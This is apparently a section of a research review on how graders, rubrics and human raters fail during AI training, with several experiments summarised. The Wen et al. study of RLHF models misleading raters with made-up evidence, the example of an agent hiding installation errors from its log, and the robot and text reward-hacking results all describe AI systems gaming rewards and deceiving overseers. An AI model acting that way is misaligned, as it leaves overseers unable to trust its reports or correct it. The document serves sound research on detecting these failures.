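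Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. The table shows average scores over steps 400 to 600, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training. The ordinary science run had earlier peaked at 67.5% and the dropout run at 69.8%, both well above these averages. A developer who could recognise the peak would gain more by stopping there than by continuing with dropout.

The 2-point medical gain may be due to chance. When the researchers trained a smaller medical model twice with the same dropout setting, it scored 23.1% in one run and 26.2% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs, although the 7-point science gain is harder to attribute to chance. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the answers differ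 most.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raised the reported scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the smaller medical model, though, and ordinary dropout scored about a point higher in an earlier pair of runs with that model. Dropout can also be combined with methods such as *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs defects in the rubric before training.

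**New criteria during training.** A fixed rubric can't cover every habit a policy will develop. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards any mention of limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. Their method has a language model compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and write criteria for any important differences that the rubric doesn't cover. One of the new criteria is that the answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". Ordinary rubrics lack criteria like this, which check that something is absent.

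The method did better than adding the same general criteria to every prompt, which scored 44.4% on AlpacaEval. But much of the improvement on that benchmark comes from longer answers. The ordinary human-written rubric raised the score from 30.0% to 46.4%, but that gain disappeared after adjusting for length. The updated rubrics kept an advantage of about 2 points after the adjustment.

**Negative criteria.** Adding penalties is the most direct response to rubrics that mostly reward what an answer includes, but the positive criteria can easily outweigh a small penalty. In the fever rubric, an otherwise perfect answer that recommends unnecessary antibiotics still earns 0.8. *V-Rubrics* (2026) describes a stricter rule: a confirmed violation cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria, so the same answer would earn 0. ProRubric's failure clauses work similarly within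 each group, and they raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. A veto also means that one false alarm from the grader can cancel the reward for a good answer.

Once a policy has learned to avoid the obvious form of a fault, the penalty for that fault teaches it nothing more. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a language model rewrites such penalties to catch subtler forms of the fault but keeps their point values the same.

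**Separating excellent from good answers.** Zhang and colleagues start from a mathematical result about training with a KL penalty of strength β. The ideal policy under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 1.0 by about 148 times as much as that of an answer with a reward of 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards, so a rubric does the most damage when it misjudges those answers.

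One method scores a set of answers from strong models, takes the top two, and has GPT-4.1 write criteria that tell them apart. It then repeats the process with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Across 1,000 prompts, the rubric's accuracy in picking the better of two strong answers rose from 40.3% to 47.9%. Ties count as errors, so accuracy can be below 50%. On pairs of weaker answers, it rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Policies trained with the improved rubrics kept their quality for much longer, but it still declined eventually.

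GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and chose the winners on the health prompts, so the win rate partly measures how well the rubrics capture GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench scores are more independent, but they can also rise while answers become less appropriate, as they did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The method may even add to the imbalance between rewarding what an answer includes and penalizing what it should leave out. In health, the most common change to the rubrics was to require explicit statements or justifications (16.7% of all changes), while new penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tries to discourage unnecessary criteria by comparing rubrics on synthetic pairs of answers, but it has to refine the rubric for each prompt separately, which takes a lot of compute with a large training set.

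## Grading by people

People write the rubrics and label the test cases that developers use to check other graders, so it matters how often people credit work that only looks done. They make this mistake for much the same reasons models do. A paid rater may have only a few minutes for each item, and often sees a log or a closing message rather than the system the agent worked on. Some tasks also take nearly as much work to check properly as to do. To be sure that a summary of a novel is accurate, for example, a rater has to read the novel.

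### Three minutes for a 15-minute story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a much-cited experiment on this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method used to train the grasping robot, in which a reward model learns to stand in for the raters. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions and another to write programs, and had people grade the results before and after RLHF.

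Each question came with two possible answers and a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, and the passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read. The researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on the public's comparisons of different models' responses on the website Chatbot Arena.

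In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to grade each program and could run it on their own inputs. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate a rater. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

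Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

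The last column gives the evaluators' false-positive rate on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators were wrong about these items more than half the time after training. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

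Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence. The untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsense, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, using made-up statistics, selective quotations or a chain of reasoning with one subtle flaw. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which people found hard to read, so they relied on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

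As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less.

### A dispute about the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs caused much of the effect. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were never given the story, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. Training could therefore teach the policy little except how to sound right.

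Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question-answering training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, they also saw reward rise without any gain in accuracy. When they switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the story cut as before, they found almost no learning and no reward hacking. But they count reward hacking only when accuracy falls as reward rises, so they would not count a policy that grew more persuasive at constant accuracy.

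The critique covers only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. For programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect. In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the story on purpose because busy raters can't check long articles. The original paper doesn't mention either choice.

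The human results still show that people with little time often approve wrong answers that a model has learned to make convincing. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, especially when the model has the information it needs to do the task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating and misleading language became more common, but this doesn't show how many people the language would fool.

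### Raters who see only part of what happened

A reward model without the story is an extreme case of a problem that Lang and colleagues analyse mathematically. They assume that the rater sees part of an attempt, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief. If G is the attempt's true value and G_obs is the value the rater expects, then

overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G)

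underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs)

Compared with the policy that has the highest true value, a policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimate is larger and it looks better to the rater. It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimate is smaller but its true value is lower. An overjustifying policy loses too much true value by giving the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

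Their example of an agent that can keep a failed CUDA installation out of the log shows how both can happen. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA as well adds 10 points. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the errors, because the user dislikes having errors hidden. The total after a failure is therefore 1 − 5 = −4 if the agent logs the errors and 1 − 6 = −5 if it hides them.

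Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it stopped after the drivers. The rater therefore values the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. A hidden failure then looks 2 points better to the rater than an honest one, although it is actually 1 point worse.

The table gives average values for this case and for one where installation rarely works and the rater is very suspicious:

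| Agent's choice after the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | How it looks | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best choice is to install CUDA and log any errors, but training selects the agent that hides errors, because its apparent value, 4.5, is the highest. This is deceptive inflation. With these numbers, hiding errors has the highest apparent value until the rater's suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%.

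Making the rater more suspicious doesn't necessarily help, though. In the second case the agent should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious rater may think it is hiding a failure. Training then selects for overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training method an exact model of what the rater sees and believes. This fixed the second case but not the first, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The feedback therefore can't reveal how the user values each setting. In practice, nobody knows a real rater's beliefs that precisely. A log that the agent can't edit is a simpler remedy, because the rater would see every failure and judge each choice at its true value.

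### How often experts agree

Experts with plenty of time still disagree about AI systems' work. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, had experts compare pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts made mistakes independently, each expert would have been right about 82% of the time.

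Graders tend to disagree most when they have to follow the reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI-written proofs of research-level problems. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. On an overall scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same grade in 56.2% of cases and were within one point in 89.6%. The benchmark's main graders may be more reliable, because they know their own problems better than these graders did.

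Medicine shows a similar spread. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers from five AI models as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.61. One model was right only 13.6% of the time, so two people who marked that share of its answers correct at random would still agree on about three quarters of them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians' rubrics were used to rank ten AI outputs for the same case. The typical correlation between two clinicians' rankings was 0.38 to 0.57, so they put roughly 69% to 79% of pairs of outputs in the same order.

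The form of an answer may also affect agreement between graders. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, the kappa between two experts fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the answers came from models prompted to reason step by step. The content of the answers also changed, so presentation wasn't the only difference.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) gives clearer evidence that a good description can mislead experts. The study used research ideas about language models that experts had already scored as written proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote some of the ideas, and human researchers wrote the rest. Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 ideas to people who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

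| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas as written proposals, but they lost that lead once the projects were carried out. The human ideas finished ahead, though by too little to be reliable with 43 projects. Poor execution is unlikely to explain the change, because reviewers rated both groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the idea. In most cases, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its later score.

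### Research that people can't reliably check

Some research never produces a result that could correct a reviewer in this way. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers plans to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next, more capable AI is safe. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The second condition matters because people can judge some tasks well without a clear standard. For example, they can easily tell whether an image shows a bus, even though it's hard to define what makes it show one.

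One such task is deciding what an experiment implies. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they test substitutes, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and have to judge how much the results reveal about what it would do. Another is combining evidence. In an invented example, ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about 6 in a million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, that probability is 30%. A reviewer could check every study carefully and still miss the shared assumption.

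Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be harder for people to grade. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce more work than people can review carefully. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but in AI safety research, a developer might release a dangerous model before that happens.

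Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but don't measure it, and they acknowledge that human research also contains errors and that many current AI errors are easy to catch. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the closest test of the claim about approval, but the dispute over it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The point about missing feedback is stronger because it doesn't depend on how AI systems make mistakes. If reviewers are wrong in the same direction and no outcome ever corrects them, their agreement is not evidence that the work is sound.

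### Aids for raters

**More time and more raters.** None of these studies isolates the effect of extra time. An hour wasn't enough for the GDPval experts to agree, but a few minutes might have been worse. The evidence on adding raters is better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. A vote among five people would be right about 90% of the time if each had a 75% chance of being right on every sentence and they made mistakes independently. The smaller gain suggests that people tend to get the same sentences wrong, which a vote can't correct.

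**Tools.** The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs from the trained model. The model had been rewarded for passing easy tests, and the students also wrote easy tests. Raters probably need different tests, such as ones with large or unusual inputs. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

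**Access to the end state.** The research-idea study is the best evidence here that seeing the result changes experts' verdicts, but getting those results took about 100 hours of work per idea. Checking a refund or a software installation may require only a database query or a protected log.

**Help from AI.** Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of the sentences, well above the human majority vote. It searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Giving people just those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

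The researchers then tested ten ways of helping raters check the difficult sentences. The most effective was to show them the search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that raters were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences. When raters also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much, even though it was less accurate than they were on these sentences. As the raters improved with practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who introduces such an aid should therefore keep comparing raters who have it with raters who don't.

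For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people graded AI-written mathematical proofs, and partway through the project they began to see a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini model. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the summaries didn't bias the graders, but it doesn't show that the graders caught more errors.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better-trained judges, clearer displays or structured discussion will be enough for the hardest research questions. They see more promise in splitting a question into parts that are easier for people to judge. However, some parts will still need difficult judgements, and nobody yet has a good way to combine judgements whose errors are related.

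## Testing a grader before training on it

Developers commonly trust a grader if it scores successes above failures on recorded attempts, and trust the training if success then goes up. There is some evidence for the first habit from three simulated robot tasks, where Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a grader's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of policies trained with it. But a particular kind of failure that looks like success can become more common even as real success rises. In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues trained robots with graders that passed both tests, and the robots acted on the wrong object more often afterwards. The researchers also found a way to predict this before training.

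### The wrong drawer

In the first of their two tasks, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. In the second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies nearby, and stacking it instead counts as a wrong-object failure.

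The simulator tracks every joint and contact, so a program can sort each attempt into success, wrong-object failure or other failure. The graders receive only camera images, so the program's labels serve as a reference for checking their grades. Only control runs use these labels in the reward.

The main grader is Robometer, a vision-language model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. It takes the instruction and eight frames, and Luo and colleagues used its estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward. Robometer is a good test case because its developers had tried to make it tell tasks apart. They trained it partly on pairs of videos from different tasks, teaching it to give zero progress to the video that didn't match the instruction. When they trained policies on a real robot, the success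 rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer but only to 55% with RoboReward, which often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object.

Luo and colleagues used 5,040 attempts in each training run. They then tested each policy from 512 fixed starting conditions, and later moved some policies to a real robot arm without further training. In the table, "true completion" means the reward came from the simulator's own measurement of the middle drawer.

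| Reward | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points, and its 1.6-point rise in wrong-drawer failures was well within the margin of error. The starting policy, task and training method were the same, so the reward must account for the difference. All five Robometer runs showed the effect, as did three later replication runs.

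The real-robot figures come from 120 trials for each row. Robometer's policies opened the wrong drawer 29 times and the completion policies 12 times, a gap of 14.2 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. It is fairly clear that Robometer's policies made this mistake more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Judged by success rate alone, the Robometer runs looked good. In a second set of runs, on another drawer layout, the researchers compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had previously failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong drawer, training turned 302 into successes and 189 into wrong-drawer failures.

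### How the accuracy score hid it

Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 at distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures, which is barely better than guessing.

Because AUROC compares every success with every failure, it depends on the mix of failures. The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. So 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, were of the dangerous kind, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

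AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures), with λ = 72/424 ≈ 0.17

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

This is an exact identity, and it shows that the overall AUROC can stay high even when a grader does badly on a rare kind of failure. If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Across all the attempts the researchers collected on the second layout, wrong-drawer failures did tend to outscore successes (an AUROC of 0.372), and the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

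Luo and colleagues tested Robometer by keeping the videos the same and changing the instruction. When they changed it to "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so the instruction does affect them. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer should have lost their credit, but their average score rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Attempts that had opened the top drawer stayed at about 0.6. The scores depended on whether the task was to open a drawer, but apparently not on which drawer. RoboReward made the same mistake.

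Training Robometer on mismatched videos didn't prevent this, probably because a video from a different task usually shows a different action or scene. A grader can reject such a video without working out which of three drawers the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend training graders on hard negatives in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

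### Which outcomes training makes more common

As with rubric rewards, the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each attempt's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Adding this up over all the attempts with a given outcome c gives the outcome's new share:

new share of c = old share of c × (average of e^(r/β) over attempts with outcome c) / (average of e^(r/β) over all attempts)

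If the penalty is strong, training changes the policy only a little. In that case r/β is small, and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Substituting this in gives

new share of c ≈ old share of c × [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts) / β]

The bracket is greater than 1 exactly when the outcome's mean reward is above the overall mean. So under weak optimisation, a failure becomes more common if it scores better than the average attempt, even if it scores no better than success.

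Robometer's mean score on the drawer task was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Setting β to 1 gives:

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Share × e^(score) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.33 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 58% |

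This is only an illustration, because it gives every attempt the average score for its class. Luo and colleagues used the individual scores, choosing β so that the mean reward rose as much as it had in training. They calculated that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The calculation can only reweight things the starting policy already did, while real training can also produce new behaviour, which may be why the calculation underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

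Robometer correctly gave the many hopeless attempts low scores, which pulled the average down so far that wrong-drawer failures scored above it. Once the hopeless attempts had disappeared, wrong-drawer failures, with a mean score of 0.61, would be slightly below average and by the same rule should start to decline. The decline could take a very long time, though, because their mean score was only 0.03 below that of successes. On the second layout it shouldn't happen at all, because wrong-drawer failures there averaged 0.70 and successes 0.63.

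Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most and the mean becomes a poor guide. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed ways of starting the robot's movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that anyone tracking the success rate would have noticed.

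Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This confirms the predicted direction of change for selecting among responses, which is a milder test than training a model on the reward.

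### The four-step check

Because the rule depends only on what the starting policy does and how the grader scores it, a developer can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues give four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the grader.
4. Flag the grader if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

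In step 4, the meaning of "the attempts they compete with" depends on the task. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other kind of attempt, so it should be compared with the overall mean. The stacking policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and when the researchers swapped the two cubes, it largely kept reaching for the same place. If training strengthens its tendency to reach for one place, it will make fewer stacks from the other. Wrong stacks would then replace correct ones, so wrong stacks have to be compared with the mean for successes.

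The researchers applied the check to nine combinations of task and reward. In this table, the fourth row uses the second drawer layout, and "re-rendered" in the fifth row means a repaired version of Robometer's reward. Two of the stacking means, 0.52 and 0.45, are calculated from the scores the study gives for each cube and position.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
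|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured place | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
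| Stacking, target in favoured place | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, in the sense that training on the grader produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward wherever the check flagged the grader, and no more elsewhere. (The rise from 14% to 16% matches what training on true completion produced.) The researchers made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the two drawer layouts, afterwards.

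The stacking results are the most convincing because the task and the grader hardly changed between them. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two places, regardless of which cube it was. Training more than tripled the wrong stacks when the decoy was in that place, but eliminated them and raised success to 88% when the target was there.

They also show how much the choice of comparison matters. Wrong stacks would have looked dangerous in all three ordinary stacking set-ups if compared with the overall mean, because the overall means were between 0.30 and 0.34, and two of those warnings would have been false. A developer who doesn't know what a failure competes with could make both comparisons and treat either warning as a reason to look more closely.

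The check predicts the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. The gap between the two means was 0.29 for the ordinary Robometer reward and only 0.07 for Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards predicted progress at every step and stops once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. Wrong-drawer failures rose by about 11 points with each. The rewards use different scales, and the training method standardises them, so a small gap does not mean a small increase in failures.

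Testing a grader took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If there is no simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. On the real robot, 120 trials were enough to show that wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 overall.

But somebody has to supply the labels and know which failures to look for. If nobody had thought of the upper drawer, those attempts would have gone into "other failures" and the check would have found nothing. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A kind of failure that makes up 1% of attempts has about a 30% chance of not appearing in a sample of 120. The evidence so far covers two tasks, both with an obvious wrong object, and only the drawer task was tested on a real robot. The nine results share starting policies and graders, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent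 tests.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a grader, training on it less doesn't help much. On the second drawer layout, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, and both failures of this kind and success rose at every later measurement, so stopping early enough to avoid most of the harm would have given up most of the benefit.

Luo and colleagues changed the grader's input. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's saved states, put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and rendered the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed the arm in the same position but the drawer as it was at the start. The mean score for these attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for real successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

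Policies trained on this re-rendered reward did about as well as those trained on true completion. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. In the stacking set-up where Robometer had done the most damage, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the re-rendered policies and the Robometer policies succeeded about equally often, but the re-rendered policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies.

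Two controls help explain why the reset worked. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back left the fault in place, so the reset was responsible for the fix. The second control gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, it had nudged another drawer, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

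The method needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, although the resulting policy can run on a real robot. It also hides damage, because if the robot knocks over a vase that the instruction doesn't mention, the new frames show the vase standing. Some tasks require moving an object that the instruction doesn't name, such as a lid covering the requested object, so a developer would have to add it to the list of objects that stay where the robot left them. For household tasks, the method would probably need a separate check for side effects.

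The researchers also trained a small classifier on 384 labelled attempts, 91 of them successful, and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. On the second drawer layout, this raised the success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's gave almost the same result, so Robometer's score added little.

### Evidence from text

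In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a similar check on text. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. The system follows fixed rules about ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, so a program can work through all 124,416 combinations and determine exactly which features were responsible for a decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

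The researchers then built worse graders on purpose. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency grader checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and a third grader checks how many of the responsible features the explanation cites. The last two don't penalise padding, so an explanation that cites every feature gets full marks from both.

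Before training, the researchers wrote test explanations of known quality, including partial, padded and irrelevant ones. They used these to measure each grader's selection error, which is the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

| Grader | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
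| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Cites the responsible features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| States the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Apart from the last row, a larger selection error went with a worse result. The sufficiency grader gave 0.940 to a model whose true score had fallen to 0.667, and in its two runs the number of features cited per explanation rose from five or six to about eight. The decision-only grader had the largest selection error but did less harm, because nearly every explanation states the right decision and so gets the same score. In 137 of the 150 training steps, it gave the model nothing to learn from. So a developer also needs a short trial run to see how often a grader gives all the answers to a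 question the same score.

A language-model judge did no measurable harm, although it had seemed too generous at the start of training and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit it. This outcome matched the earlier audit, in which the judge had a low selection error of 0.090 on the training tasks and scored slightly too low on average. The evidence is limited to one run with one judge.

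Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings. The sufficiency grader did some damage in all 10 repeat runs, and clearly more than chance would explain in 7. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. As with the robots, an audit before training seems to predict the kind of problem better than its size.

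A grader's overall error rate is an even worse guide to how training will go. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with graders that also accepted certain wrong answers. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and the models stopped improving too early. Another accepted near misses on only one side, such as those that were too high. It accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

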